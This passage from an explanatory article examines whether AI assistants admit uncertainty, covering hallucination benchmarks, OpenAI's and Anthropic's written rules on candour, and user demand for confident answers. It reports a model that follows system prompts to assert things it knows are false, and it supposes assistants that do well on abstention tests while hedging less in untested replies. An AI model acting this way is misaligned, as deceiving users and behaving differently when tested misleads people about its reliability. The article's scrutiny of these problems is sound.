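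Assistants also need to be cautious when information is missing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a study in which chatbots worked through patients' cases, doing poorly at first but well at later stages, when they had fuller information. A doctor with only the partial record from the early stages would normally keep several diagnoses open.

### What the companies say assistants should do

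The companies' written rules call for more candour than assistants show in the tests. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, states that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a similar document, tells the model to acknowledge its uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

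Anthropic's rule is close to a definition of calibration. OpenAI's leaves more to judgement, because nearly any information "may be incorrect" and the rule sets no threshold for how likely an error must be before the model should flag it. GPT-5.5's many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience are hard to reconcile with either rule, unless the model hedged a large share of them.

Operators can also push a model away from the rules through the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. When it judged the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false. A business could therefore make the same model sound more certain by adding a few lines to the system prompt, and tests run under neutral instructions would not detect the change.

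A company also doesn't meet its own standard by adding general disclaimers. Anthropic has said it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A reminder on every medical answer, like a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes, wouldn't help users judge which answers to doubt.

### What the scores leave open about demand

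These results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which competition steadily makes assistants guess more, but they don't rule out that users prefer confident answers. Google may have trained Gemini 4 to abstain because its users like that, or because it was willing to lose some who don't. Voss described Carbon, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, as unreleased in November 2026, so the public had not yet used it.

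Competition may also have begun to reward candour. Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate for every leading model, so a company can attract press coverage by lowering its own. Tetlock hoped that public scores would make pundits humbler in a similar way. A customer who uses these rates to choose a model rewards abstention, but might still later give a thumbs-up to the more confident of two answers.

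Assistants could therefore score better on tests of admitting ignorance while hedging less in ordinary replies. For example, Gemini 4 could decline most of the trivia questions it doesn't know and still give unhedged advice about a job offer or a sore knee. Questions like these have no answer key, and developers depend more on people's ratings for them.
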